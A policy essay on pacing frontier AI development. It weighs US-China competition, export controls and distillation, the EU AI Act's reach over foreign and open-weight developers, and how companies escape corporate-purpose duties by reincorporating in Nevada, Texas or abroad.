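Dario Amodei's plan combines pacing AI development at home with export controls and some coordination with China. He thinks halting it is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

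Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work, but he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With a 12-month lead, a two-year slowdown at home would keep American companies ahead only if it also delayed Chinese developers by at least a year. His plan therefore depends on export controls, Chinese reliance on American models, or an agreement.

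Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead but make Chinese developers less dependent on American progress, so it wouldn't always allow a longer slowdown. For example, if it raised the lead, *g*, from 7 to 10 months and lowered the dependence, *d*, from 0.5 to 0.2, American companies could slow down by 12.5 months without falling behind, compared with 14 before. These numbers are invented.

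The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei relies too little on cooperation with other countries. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the American lead, it would probably require international coordination. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

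The disagreement is mainly about how long alignment will take. The group estimates that Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, which fits within every estimate of the American lead in the table. The United States can probably manage most such delays alone if safety requires only a few of them, but even a high *d* would not be enough if it requires a decade.

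Any agreement with China would need terms that each side could check, and there has been little progress so far. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use their September talks to discuss the loss of control of AI models and ways to moderate the pace of AI development. In July, when American officials complained about distillation, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. On 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen that both presidents were due to attend, Washington announced further limits on chip sales. Such limits may make China less willing to cooperate, but the United States could also offer to ease them in return for a slowdown.

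### Rules for anyone who sells in Europe

A government can also influence foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its market. Climate policy does something similar with charges on the carbon content of imports. In the studies that Branger and Quirion pooled, such charges cut the average leakage rate from 14% to 6%.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law.

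The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has moved to postpone separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but this does not change the main duties of frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's summer 2026 revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

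A foreign company will comply only if the market is worth more to it than compliance costs. If the rules cost $50 million a year to follow, a developer that makes $80 million a year in profit from European customers will stay, and one that makes $40 million will leave. A company that leaves can keep developing dangerous models at home, although it will have less revenue to pay for them.

Freely downloadable models weaken this incentive further. The Act covers them, and its open-source exemptions do not extend to the most powerful ones. But a developer that gives its model away has no European sales to lose, and the Commission cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models barred EU-based companies from using the versions that handle images, but a licence cannot stop someone from downloading a file. Regulators can still act against European businesses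 that build products on a forbidden model. They also have some influence over Moonshot, which sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro as well as publishing its weights.

### How purpose reform leaks

Corporate-purpose reform in the United States would not bind companies incorporated abroad either. A duty in Delaware law does not apply to Moonshot, and Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company whose directors answer to Cayman law even though its shares trade in New York. If a duty to the public made American directors more cautious, their customers could switch to foreign models, just as they could under an industry-wide rule.

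Companies can also avoid purpose reform without leaving the United States. If its board and stockholders agree, a company can escape one state's duties by reincorporating in another. Elon Musk's SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024, and the file-storage company Dropbox left for Nevada in 2025. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a move from Delaware to Texas that November. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders helped fund the campaign for light AI regulation, reincorporated its main business in Nevada in July 2025 and encouraged start-ups to consider leaving Delaware too.

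Nevada and Texas both offer directors more protection. In Nevada, directors generally owe damages only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, to bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $45 billion.

Delaware's courts are unlikely to stop such moves. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), stockholders of the travel company TripAdvisor objected that a move to Nevada would protect its directors and controlling stockholder from future lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule because nobody had shown that the move was meant to avoid an existing or threatened claim. A board that moved its company out of Delaware before a new duty to the public took effect could make a similar argument.

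None of these companies left to escape a duty to the public, and most large companies have stayed in Delaware. But the moves show that companies will change states for lighter duties, and an AI developer facing a strict new duty might have a stronger reason to move. If only Delaware imposed the duty and every developer it affected left, the leakage rate would be 100%.

A federal duty or a federal charter would prevent this. Moving the parent company abroad is harder than moving it to Nevada, partly because American shareholders may have to pay tax when they exchange their shares for foreign ones. A company could avoid a limit on training in American data centres by training its models in another country, but its directors would owe the federal duty wherever the computers were.
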